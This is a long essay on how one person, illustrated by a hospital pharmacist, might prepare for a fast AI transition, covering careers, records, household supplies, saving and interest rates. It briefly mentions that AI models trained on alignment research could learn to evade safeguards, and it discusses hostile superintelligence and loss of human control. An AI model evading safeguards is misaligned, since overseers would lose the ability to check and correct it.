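If AI goes from useful tool to uncontrollable power in a week, a record has value only if somebody uses it before that week begins. Afterward, no commission will reprint the pharmacist's memo, no legislator will pick up her draft, and an accurate forecast will comfort no one. A prediction sealed until 2035 could not be used in time, but the Hugging Face reports could, because they describe a smaller failure that developers can learn from now.

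This is a serious objection to spending most of her hours on an archive, but a weak one to keeping any record at all. If she gives the one-week scenario a 30% chance, that leaves a 70% chance of a slower transition or none, and in either case someone may have years to use what she wrote. If no transition comes, her scored forecasts will help her notice that she was wrong and stop preparing for it.

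She can also reduce the time a reader would need to act. If she leaves a report recommending a paper system, someone has to read it, persuade a manager and wait for a budget. If the medical director has already signed an order telling staff to switch to paper whenever the dispensing software has been down for thirty minutes, a nurse who sees it on the wall can follow it without further approval. She would have to advocate for that signature now, and staff would have to rehearse the switch. The order might keep patients supplied with the right drugs through a sudden failure that people survive, though it would do nothing to stop a hostile superintelligence.

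## Positioning to be useful during and after the change

An order to switch to paper works only if someone on the shift knows how to run a pharmacy that way. The pharmacist could learn how, or she could join the committee that decides when it is safe to switch back. Both would be positioning, and how useful either is depends on when people need her.

The future she is preparing for has up to three phases. Before the transition, people run institutions much as they do today, while AI takes over a growing share of the tasks. A crisis lasting from a few weeks to a few years may follow, in which new capabilities arrive faster than anyone can make rules for them. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the greatest danger in roughly this period, as AI moves from human-level work to superhuman planning and research. Afterwards, AI does most work better than people can, and society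 has stabilized in some new form. She may retire before any crisis begins if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

| Asset | Who needs it before | Who needs it in a crisis | Who needs it afterwards | When AI might supply it more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Employers, auditors, safety researchers | Teams checking or repairing a failing system | Perhaps people who oversee AI | Early for routine work, later for checking and repair |
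| Policy knowledge | Legislators and agencies drafting rules | Officials with days to choose a measure | Whoever writes the new rules | Early for facts and drafting, later for knowing who will object |
| Government post | Agencies and the people they regulate | Anyone who needs a lawful decision quickly | Citizens, if governments still govern | AI may do the work early, but holds the post only if people allow it |
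| Trusted relationships | Colleagues and allies | People with no time to check a stranger | Family, patients, neighbours | Late, and perhaps never for some |
| Money | Organisations that need staff and computers | Projects that cannot wait for a grant | Anyone who still trades | AI does not replace money, but may change what it buys |
| Reputation for judgement | People choosing whom to consult | Leaders who receive conflicting advice | People deciding which AI to believe | Once AI has a clearly better record |

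### Which assets last

AI may take longer to replace a skill than its early successes suggest. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that American hospitals employ more radiologists than before, although people have long predicted that AI would replace them. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. If AI made that part two or three times as fast, each radiologist could do only 20% to 29% more work, and a hospital might respond by hiring more of them.

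This protection can disappear quickly. Todd imagines an AI that can do 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold every year. It does 4% of the job in the second year, 32% in the third and all of it in the fourth. Anyone who judged by the first two years would think the job was safe. He expects a skill to gain value if AI struggles to finish the task, the skill makes AI more useful, people would buy much more of the result, and others need a long time to learn it. By these standards, the pharmacist should learn to tell when an AI system's dosing advice is wrong, rather than to summarize drug trials.

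Policy knowledge goes out of date at different speeds. Caleb Watney runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he recalls that two or three years ago AI safety specialists wanted models to learn from alignment research so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that models should not learn from this research, because it can also teach them to evade safeguards. Someone who had learned only the earlier recommendation would have had to start again. An adviser's knowledge of which official can issue an emergency order, and what evidence that official will ask for, stays useful much longer.

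A government post matters in a crisis because its holder can act at once and with authority. Watney notes that at least twice in the nuclear age the outcome depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. Smaller roles also depend on paperwork that people complete beforehand. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, hospitals could not accept help from many doctors and nurses because nobody could check their licences quickly enough. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme under which states register health volunteers and verify their credentials before an emergency. The pharmacist could sign up in an evening, but would find it hard to get verified during a crisis.

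It is harder to predict which relationships will matter. In Watney's experience, a congressional aide someone meets while working on visas may be the person whose help they need a year later to change science policy. This is a reason to get to know people through shared work rather than collect contacts who might become important.

Watney expects good people to be scarcer than funds for the institutions he wants to build, while Todd thinks donations still achieve a lot. Todd cites METR, which had about thirty promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Both could be right, because METR competes for staff with AI companies that pay enormous salaries, and money can help it hire.

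In a crisis, money is most useful if its owner can spend it immediately. Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and others set up in April 2020, aimed to decide on applications for Covid research within 48 hours. In a survey its founders published the next year, 64% of the recipients who answered said their work would not have happened without the grant. Recipients have a reason to flatter a funder, but even half that figure would be impressive. The pharmacist can't fund laboratories, but any savings beyond what her household needs would let her respond just as quickly.

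### A few windows or many small decisions

An August 2026 essay on policy careers argues that most career advice wrongly assumes the world a person trains for will still exist when the training ends. Its example is an ordinary career that produces about two points of impact a year for thirty years or more. Someone with that career can sensibly spend the early years on credentials, since they will have plenty of time to use them.

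According to the essay, AI companies may be able to fully automate AI research in about four years, with roughly a 10% chance that this will be possible within one. If so, a few windows of opportunity may account for most of a person's lifetime impact, and nobody can predict when they will open. In an invented example where three windows each provide 20 points of impact and an ordinary year provides two, missing one window would lose as much impact as ten ordinary years provide. The essay therefore recommends doing useful policy work now, staying close to where windows may open, and keeping enough slack to drop everything when one does. On these assumptions, a six-year doctorate looks like a very bad bet. The essay also recommends retrying failed ideas, because officials who ignored a proposal in March may be interested by August.

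Watney puts more weight on the time between windows. He expects AI policy to consist mostly of institutions making slightly better decisions as the facts change, with some bursts of activity. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, for example, the United States created NASA, DARPA and a major education programme within a year. The people who are ready for such a moment will often be those who have been doing related routine work. His view is more encouraging for the pharmacist, because a hospital committee that makes twenty sensible decisions about AI has done some good even if no window ever opens.

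The essay is most encouraging about how fast newcomers can rise, reporting first-hand that many people have gone from knowing very little to being a top expert in some corner of AI policy within 12 months. A plausible explanation is that parts of the field are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and that a determined reader can cover nearly everything written on a narrow topic in a few months. AI failures in hospital dispensing might well be such a topic.

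Still, this is one person's observation, and the essay doesn't say how many people spent the same 12 months and got nowhere. It recommends studying what the fast risers did week by week, but that alone would be misleading, since the people who failed may have done exactly the same things. An expert in a niche also needs someone powerful to care about that niche.

### Who mattered in March 2020

The essay compares the coming years to the start of the Covid pandemic. According to the essay, some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. It doesn't count how many people were in each group, which would be hard to do well. The best-known cases suggest that the preparation people needed depended on the task.

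Most of the people who supplied vaccines, models and early tests had started their work long before the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had already worked out how to stabilise a key protein in related coronaviruses. This helped them and Moderna inject their first volunteer on 16 March 2020, 63 days after settling on the vaccine's genetic sequence. On the same day, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if people did nothing to slow the epidemic. The forecast helped push the government towards a lockdown. It came from a model that Ferguson had first written for influenza more than a decade earlier.

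In Seattle, the infectious disease specialist Helen Chu had many nasal swabs from a flu study and a laboratory able to test them for the new virus, but she lacked the authority to do so, and officials refused her permission. Her team tested them anyway in late February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled, a sign that it was already spreading locally.

Others had no prior standing in public health. On 10 March Tomas Pueyo, an executive at an online education company, published an essay urging governments to act, which drew about 40 million views in under two weeks. In April Youyang Gu, a data scientist in his twenties with no training in epidemiology, built a model of Covid deaths that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention soon included among its published forecasts.

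Famous successes can't show how often either kind of person succeeds, but these examples do give a reason not to rely on speed alone. The newcomers interpreted public data and explained it well, which AI now helps almost anyone to do. Nobody could have acquired Chu's swabs, the vaccine researchers' years of laboratory work or Ferguson's standing with the government in a fortnight. In an AI crisis, a clever person with no position may therefore be less valuable than in 2020, and a person with access or authority more valuable.

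Many people who had not planned for a pandemic were also useful that spring. Patients on ventilators needed far more sedatives than usual and hospitals ran short, so pharmacists who knew the substitutes could help immediately.

### How long to train

In an interview recorded in May 2026, Todd plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AI that can do almost any remote job follows by about 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing improvements and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

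Todd suggests that most people should plan for a date slightly later than the fastest scenario, which he reaches by averaging two arguments. Some people conclude that everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would count for most. Todd replies that someone who has just started college could do little by 2029, but might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much after ten years of working her way up in government. Qureshi (2026), summarising the interview, says that a new graduate and a senior official have wildly different leverage. An established professional has less to gain from more training and can concentrate on the near term.

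80,000 Hours' undated guide *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* advises people over about 25 with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and talking to people in the field, and then apply for jobs. At ten hours a week, the pharmacist could finish the reading and conversations in two to twenty weeks. Someone at the start of a career may need one to three years to build a skill first, though the guide suggests applying for a few entry-level jobs and fellowships straight away.

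Todd also suggests asking people at organisations she might join what she should do next to have the best chance of a job there in three months. He recommends a small project that shows employers what she can do. A tested plan for dispensing drugs during an AI failure would be a good choice, and her hospital could use it even if no one hired her. Many of the jobs attract a lot of applicants, so not everyone who follows this route succeeds. He suggests that those who get no offers spend one or two years learning a useful skill in any job that will teach it, or contribute from the job they have. The organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often said they were short of people for management, hiring and accounts, so she doesn't need to become a programmer.

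The guide also says that a year spent becoming 30% more productive is probably worthwhile, because useful work should remain possible for another 4 to 15 years. The gain makes up for the lost year only if that period lasts longer than about four years and four months, so the training would fall just short of being worthwhile at the low end of the range. The advice also suits only people who can train full time. The pharmacist would need about four years to fit the same training into her spare hours, so unless she leaves her job she should prefer things she can learn in months.

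The organisation's sense of urgency has changed more than once. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) originally referred to artificial general intelligence by 2030. In January 2026 the organisation changed this to "within the next decade" and said it thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. Six months later, 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) described an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The job board stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but kept junior ones because they teach skills people could later use in AI. Its manager called a plateau "very unlikely", two months after Todd had listed it as one of his three scenarios.

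80,000 Hours acknowledges that it could be wrong and links to job boards that focus on other causes. Its manager also argues that a person's fit for a type of work, such as operations or communications, usually doesn't depend on the cause. This is truer of accountants than of pharmacists, much of whose value lies in their knowledge of medicines. A pharmacist therefore has a better reason than most people to look for AI problems within her own field.

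### What can wait for better AI

Some preparation is wasted because AI will soon do the job better. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse examine a sweeping version of this idea, that people should work only on making superintelligence safe. The argument is that if superintelligence turns out to be hostile, no other preparation will matter, and if it does what people want, it can solve their other problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until it does. They also think most work on nanotechnology can wait.

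The chemist's case depends heavily on when the better AI arrives. Waiting does little harm if it comes in two years, but if it comes in twenty, patients will have gone without treatments that people could have found.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think other problems will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country. Superintelligence developed later wouldn't fix this, because the same group would control it. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone has AI good enough to repair the damage.

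In other cases, the chance to prevent a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could shape how they build drone armies later. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the wealth that superintelligence creates to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree to share. They would have to agree before either has won, because the winner would have no reason to sign.

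Time lags matter most to somebody choosing a career. New institutions take years to negotiate, and officials who don't already know the background may be unable to learn it once events speed up. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so many of the people in charge during a sudden transition will have been in their posts when it began. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that people should act early to get responsible leaders into those posts. Anyone who wants such a post should start early for the same reason.

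Preparation can also affect how soon people benefit from AI. Privacy rules and slow procurement may stop an institution from using a system that could save it, and staff may not trust advice from a tool they have never used. The pharmacist can leave the invention of new antibiotics to AI, but she should work ahead of time on getting AI systems through her hospital's security review and putting the medication records into a form that a new system could read in an emergency.

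MacAskill and Moorhouse support all this with argument and examples rather than data. They also assume that people will stay in charge long enough to benefit, and a more radical objection is that people will not.

### Whether human work will matter afterwards

The objection runs as follows:

1. After a sudden change, AI will soon do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
2. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, human work will have almost no effect on what happens.
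3. Skills, posts and relationships are useful to others only through the effects of a person's work.
4. Therefore, positioning oneself for the time after the change is worthless.

Many people who expect a sudden transition accept that AI will soon do nearly all work. Even under a plan of Kokotajlo's in which governments slow AI down, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). But people may still have time to be useful. 80,000 Hours expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after human-level AI arrives.

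Wages could also depend heavily on whether people are still needed for a small share of work. Todd describes an economic model by Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold as AI spreads, then crash some years after it can do every important task. If AI never manages the last 1%, wages in the model keep rising because everyone moves into the remaining work. Todd doesn't know which outcome is more likely. An economy run entirely by machines might use energy so much more efficiently that employing people would waste it.

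The inference that cheap AI will make people powerless is weaker, because work can have large effects even if it sells for little. A judge's ruling decides a case because others accept her authority, and it would still do so if a machine could write a better ruling for a penny. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if people stay in control after superintelligence, they will still make hugely important decisions, based partly on what they already know.

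Officials keep their authority only as long as others accept it. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that no obvious mechanism would keep the politics of 2026 in force after AI reaches human level, and that even describing a future in which present laws still apply is an unsolved problem. When the United States occupied Japan in 1945, it governed largely through the existing Japanese civil service because it needed people who could run the country. A government with millions of capable AI systems would not have that need. If officials keep their authority, it will be because those in control of the AI choose to respect it or because earlier rules make them.

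This last possibility is the best reply to the claim that assets matter only through later work, because what a person does before the change can affect what happens after it. If a regulator writes a rule in 2027 that a human must approve certain uses of force, and AI developers build it into their systems, the rule may last long after her expertise is obsolete. Money may also keep its value after human labour has lost most of its own. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* assumes that labour loses nearly all its market value and argues that money will still be valuable unless a single AI plans the whole economy. This would benefit people who have a lot of money, provided that somebody still enforces their ownership of it.

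Some kinds of help don't depend on doing a task better than a machine. A frightened patient may want a pharmacist he has known for years to explain what is happening, and may want this more when everything else has become strange. Todd cites the economist Alex Imas's term "relational jobs" for work that people value partly because a human does it. Such work would not steer the future of civilisation, but it would serve the aim of positioning, which is to be useful to others.

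So the objection is right about the many assets that would help her only by letting her sell expert work after the change. If she expects AI to do nearly everything by 2031, she should not spend three years on a qualification that starts to pay that year. But the objection doesn't apply to what she might do before the transition, during a crisis, or if the transition comes slowly. Since what will be useful afterwards is so uncertain, it makes sense to choose assets for the earlier phases and treat any later value as a bonus.

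### Preparation that never ends

A person preparing for a crisis can keep preparing indefinitely, because no one can tell her that she has failed until the crisis comes. There is always another course to take or a more senior post to wait for. If she expects the transition in 2028, she can study until 2027, and if forecasts then move to 2031, she can enrol in another course.

Even people who give this advice for a living can find it hard to follow. In 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours told readers it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because he thought the work suited his skills and would produce people who could switch to AI later. That was a reasonable argument for flexibility, but he now says he almost wishes he had followed the advice, and that many of those who did hold senior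 positions.

Waiting has another drawback when the asset a person is saving will expire. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that machine learning researchers have real power over AI companies today because they can refuse to work for the reckless ones, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their research. A researcher who waits for the decisive moment to use her influence may therefore no longer have it.

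Deadlines seem to help, especially if somebody else sets them. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) paid 60 students to proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who chose their own deadlines found fewer, and those who could hand in everything at the end found the fewest. The study was small and the task was dull, but the result matches most people's experience of such work.

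The pharmacist could therefore pair each piece of preparation with something she has promised to another person. If she takes a course on AI in hospitals, she can promise the emergency planner a rehearsal of a week-long outage by the end of March. The rehearsal would be useful even if the crisis came in April and she never finished the course. If she misses the deadline, she should ask the planner for a new date and put off the next course until the rehearsal is over.

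## Preparing oneself and one's household

The pharmacist can't help at the hospital during a long outage if she has to stay home because her family has run out of water. When Kristine Qureshi and colleagues (2005) asked more than 6,000 health workers in and around New York what would keep them from work in a disaster, child care and fear for their families were among the main answers. So she has reason to spend some time on personal preparation even if she mostly wants to help others.

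Emergency preparation deserves limited effort because it matters only if things go badly but one person's measures still help, as in a pandemic that somebody started using AI or a cyberattack that stops card payments for a week. Supplies won't save anyone if AI kills everyone, and nobody will need them if AI makes everyone rich or life goes on as before.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, reasons similarly about household decisions. He plans for rapid AI progress at work but has mostly ignored it at home. He judged solar panels by past returns and electricity prices, saves for retirement, and is raising his children for something like the world of the recent past. He thinks most futures with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad, and that his savings would make little difference in either. His private choices matter most if AI turns out to be about as transformative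 as the internet, so that is the future he plans for at home.

Kaufman's argument works well for solar panels but less well for savings, because it leaves out futures between the extremes. AI could put the pharmacist out of work for years without killing her or making her rich. One reader also replied that a person's health and money at some crucial moment might determine whether they get to live for a very long time. He admitted that he didn't live by this argument, partly because he expected AI progress to stall first.

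### Cheap precautions

The best precautions are cheap and help in many kinds of emergency, so they don't depend on predicting what will go wrong. Stored water is useful after a flood, a burst main or a cyberattack on the water company. A bunker is very expensive and helps in few emergencies.

Recent failures suggest what a household might need. In February 2024 a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, left pharmacies across the United States struggling to check patients' insurance, and some patients had to pay full price or go without their medicine. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day, and people with cash and a battery radio could still buy food and hear the news. The Swedish government advises households to be able to manage for a week without help.

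The pharmacist could meet that standard with water, food that needs no cooking, cash, a torch, a radio and a reserve of any regular medicines. She could also agree on a code word with her family, since criminals already use AI to imitate relatives' voices. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin (2026) suggests keeping copies of irreplaceable files on an offline drive in case a cyberattack destroys the originals.

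Suppose all this costs $300 and lasts five years, or $60 a year. If she thinks there is a 3% chance each year of an emergency in which she would need the supplies, they are worth buying as long as having them in that emergency would be worth at least $2,000 to her. This calculation doesn't require any belief about transformative AI. It also gives her a reason to limit what she buys, because a third month's food helps only in an emergency that lasts more than two months. A week of effort and a few hundred dollars should be enough.

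### Whether to save more or less

Money is harder to decide about. In October 2026 several outlets reported that Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had stopped saving for retirement. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) quotes his interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, for the series *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. Soares said he had a retirement account from his time at Google but "I haven't contributed for a decade", so he stopped in about 2016, long before ChatGPT or this year's events.

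The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement. He now thinks AI will more likely than not cause human extinction within ten years, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He doesn't regard this as inevitable, and Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, quotes him saying he does everything he can to prevent it. Elon Musk thinks people needn't worry about retirement savings because he expects AI and robots to make everything abundant.

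Todd advises people to save more, because AI might cause wages to collapse and leave them with only their savings to live on. Soares does what sounds like the opposite because he is worried about a different risk, that he won't be alive to spend his savings.

A small model shows how both choices can make sense. Suppose a person lives for two periods, now and later, cares equally about both, and earns no interest. She has log utility, meaning each doubling of her spending adds the same satisfaction. She has 100 to divide between the periods and no other income.

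If she is sure of her future, she saves 50. If there is only a probability *p* that her savings will be useful, she should save until the last dollar saved brings as much expected satisfaction as the last dollar spent. With savings of *s*, this happens when 1/(100 − *s*) = *p*/*s*, so she saves 100*p*/(1 + *p*). The result is the same whether savings become useless because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want.

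| Money now | Income later | Chance that savings are useless | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0% | 50 |
| 100 | None | 10% | 47 |
| 100 | None | 50% | 33 |
| 100 | None | 80% | 17 |
| 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| 50 | None | 0% | 25 |
| 50 | None | 50% | 17 |
| 50 | 90% chance of 50, 10% chance of none | 0% | 10 |

The first four rows describe Soares's worry, that savings may become useless. Todd's worry is that people will lose their income. Someone who earns 50 in each period has no reason to save, but if she expects no income later, she saves 25. If she also sees a 50% chance that savings will be useless, she still saves 17.

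A 10% chance that savings will be useless lowers saving only from 50 to 47. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of extinction within a decade at roughly that level, according to Mint. A 10% chance of losing all later income has a larger effect, raising saving from zero to 10, a fifth of what the person earns now. If she faces both risks, she still saves about 9. So someone who thinks disaster is possible but unlikely, and who also sees a real chance of losing her income, has more reason to save than someone who expects nothing to change.

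The model exaggerates this effect because having nothing is infinitely bad under log utility. If the state or her family would give her 10 in the second period after she lost her income, she would save about 6 instead of 10. The model also ignores investment returns. Under the model, anyone with a 50% chance of survival should still have some savings, but Soares could be following it because he already has a retirement account. If that account holds a third of everything he has to spend over his life, he would add nothing. Critics called him a millionaire who can afford not to save, though tv3.lt notes in *„Nustojau taupyti pensijai“* that there is no public information about his wealth. The pharmacist shouldn't copy him without knowing how much he has.

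Being wrong is also expensive. If someone stopped saving $5,000 a year in 2016 because she expected the world to end within a decade, she would now have about $63,000 less in savings, assuming 5% annual growth after inflation. She would have had the $50,000 to spend, but she would now have to save much more to catch up.

It also matters when the pharmacist can get at her money. She can draw on her seven months of savings at any time, but withdrawals from American retirement accounts before the age of 59½ usually incur a 10% penalty on top of tax. Kaufman suspects he was wrong to tie up money in solar panels, because he might have wanted to use it differently as the world changed. But employers often add to what a worker puts into a retirement account, and that money will matter a great deal in her old age if the transition never comes.

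### What nuclear fear did to saving

Some evidence suggests that people save less when they fear a catastrophe. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) took a standard statistical model of saving in the United States after the Second World War and added measures of how threatening nuclear war seemed. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. Americans tended to save less when the threat seemed greater.

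Many other things changed over those decades, so the economist Joel Slemrod later worked with the political scientist Bruce Russett to study individuals. Their paper, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down. The pattern remained after they allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

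Telephone surveys can't prove that fear caused people to save less. An anxious person who has just lost a job may fear war and also spend her savings, without either causing the other, and controls can't rule out every link of this kind. Still, the correlation is in the direction the two-period model predicts, and the studies suggest that some people act on such fears. Nuclear war never came, so anyone who saved less because they feared it reached retirement with less money, even if their fear was reasonable at the time.

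### What interest rates reveal

In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, can indicate whether investors expect AI to transform or end the world. People who expect to be much richer later, or dead, have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expected either outcome, lenders would become scarce and borrowers would have to offer them a higher real rate.

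In a common textbook formula with log utility, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth of their spending plus the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1%, expected growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. It rises to 12% if people expect growth of 11%, or to 8% if they expect 2% growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year.

Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so someone who expects a sudden transition should take their apparent doubt about it seriously. But the conclusion depends on a link between AI and interest rates that economists disagree about.

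Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most human work. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. The model allows for differences between households, which matter because rapid economic growth need not make every worker richer. People who fear for their wages may save more, as Todd advises, which pushes interest rates down.

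An earlier model by the same economist, Maresca (2025), gave the opposite result. In it, households build up wealth before transformative AI arrives because wealth will give them an advantage afterwards. They accept a lower return on productive capital in exchange, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. One researcher can reach either result by changing his assumptions, which is a good reason not to infer timelines from the bond market.

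Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. If growth brings treatments that nobody can buy today, for example, people may want to save for them even though they expect to be richer. Others doubt that people who expect doom would borrow heavily. Perhaps people plan for survival in the same way that a card player in a losing position assumes the next cards will be good, since nothing she does matters otherwise. The comparison isn't exact, because the card player gives up nothing by assuming she will be lucky, whereas someone who saves for a future that never comes gives up things she could have enjoyed.

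Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that the transition is far away. Assuming that she knows better than the market and can profit from it would be just as risky for the pharmacist. Kaufman also suspects that investors are underestimating AI, but he hasn't acted on this because he finds it hard to tell which companies will do better than their share prices already reflect.

### The fear of a permanent underclass

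Some people in Silicon Valley think the next few years are their last chance to get rich. They argue that once AI can do all work, nobody will be able to rise by talent or effort, and anyone without capital will be stuck in a "permanent underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* traces the word "underclass" to older American debates about poverty. If the fear is justified, the pharmacist might have to put saving ahead of almost everything else.

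*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the most careful case for owning capital. Machines and workers now depend on each other, so a third hammer is not much use to a person with two hands. When the rich build more machines, each machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, which limits inequality. They argue that if robots can do the work, more machines will stay useful without more workers, and nearly all income will eventually go to the machines' owners.

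Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and ordinary houses don't help build robots or computers.

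The gap would then grow, because the rich tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Suppose two households start with the same wealth and earn 20% a year. One saves everything, while the other spends enough that its wealth grows by only 10% a year. After twenty years, the first has nearly six times as much as the second, but the second still has almost seven times what it started with. Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with shares of the total, but someone who only wants a comfortable life may do well with a tiny share of a vast economy.

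One proposal is to tax capital heavily, with higher rates for the rich. A democracy might find this easier than taxing work, since it would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But owners can invest abroad. At a 5% return, an investor who moves only new investment to a low-tax country would have most of her wealth there in around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take about a year. Governments would therefore have to agree on the tax.

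All this depends on full automation, and Trammell and Patel make no claim about when that will happen. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht challenges both their claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero and their claim that a global tax on capital is essentially the only remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people who debate the economics of AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One such assumption here is that people will still respect property rights.

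Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, attacks this assumption directly. His argument has three stages:

1. AI does all work better and more cheaply than people, so workers lose their economic power.
2. Owners then depend entirely on the state to enforce their claims. Governments now have a reason to respect property, because people work less if they expect to lose what they earn. AI systems would keep working whoever owned them, so a government at war could take the companies and lose nothing.
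3. Officials are slower and less capable than AI. Countries that leave decisions to AI defeat those that don't, until people no longer govern anywhere.

On this view, buying shares to join the future elite is pointless, because there will be no human elite. The second stage is plausible but not certain. States have often seized property in wartime, but they have also protected idle landowners for centuries after the landowners stopped providing soldiers. Trammell and Patel add that ordinary people could keep political power after losing their economic importance, since power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. That possibility isn't reassuring, but it is another reason Borretti's outcome may not happen.

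In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that worrying about one's relative wealth after the AI transition is a waste of time. He sees futures ruled by a few rich owners as a small set of possibilities between extinction and plenty. Even in those futures, he expects the owners to be generous enough for everyone to live well. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, and jokes that the worst case is to own only a moon. He would rather people spent the years before the transition on something worth remembering than on trying to end up richer than everyone else.

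Alexander offers no evidence that the shoreline is tiny, and one man's pledge provides little security. He is also writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley, whereas the pharmacist needs to pay rent if her wages fall several years before any abundance reaches her. Where she lives could also matter. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that countries without advanced AI companies could be left behind even if AI goes well for the countries that have them. Governments of the countries left behind would have less AI wealth to tax on behalf of their citizens.

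For a household like hers, Alexander and Borretti both make a good case against sacrificing everything for a fortune, which she is very unlikely to get anyway. Trammell and Patel say that someone who starts without great wealth and wants a noticeable share of the future would have to take unusual risks and would probably lose their money. Losing hers would defeat the purpose of savings meant to support her through a period without work. A modest reserve is useful even if Borretti is right about the distant future, because she would still have living expenses in the years before it.

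### Choices that are hard to undo

Someone who saves too little this year can save more next year. Some other choices are much harder to reverse, so they shouldn't depend on a predicted date for the transition that forecasters may change again in a few months.

Levin thinks most people in their thirties or younger are better off spending a dollar now than keeping it until after 2050, and he urges them to take the family trip to Italy, but he doesn't tell them to borrow all they can to pay for it. A $10,000 debt at 20% interest grows to nearly $25,000 in five years if the borrower pays nothing. Someone who borrowed because she expected to be dead or rich by then would be in serious trouble if she was neither, and the debt would make it harder for her to change jobs in the meantime.

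Beliefs about AI can affect which risks people take and when they get treatment. Levin argues that if medicine is about to lengthen lives, a young person who rides a motorcycle is risking more years than she thinks. He notes that accidents, suicide and homicide cause about 58% of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44. Wearing a seat belt and getting help for depression are good ideas whatever happens with AI. Putting off treatment in the hope of a better one is riskier. Kaufman is somewhat more willing to live with his painful wrists while he waits for medicine to improve, which may be reasonable for a stable condition. But hoping for better medicine would be a bad reason to delay treating a condition that gets worse, since even a drug that AI designs quickly may need years of trials.

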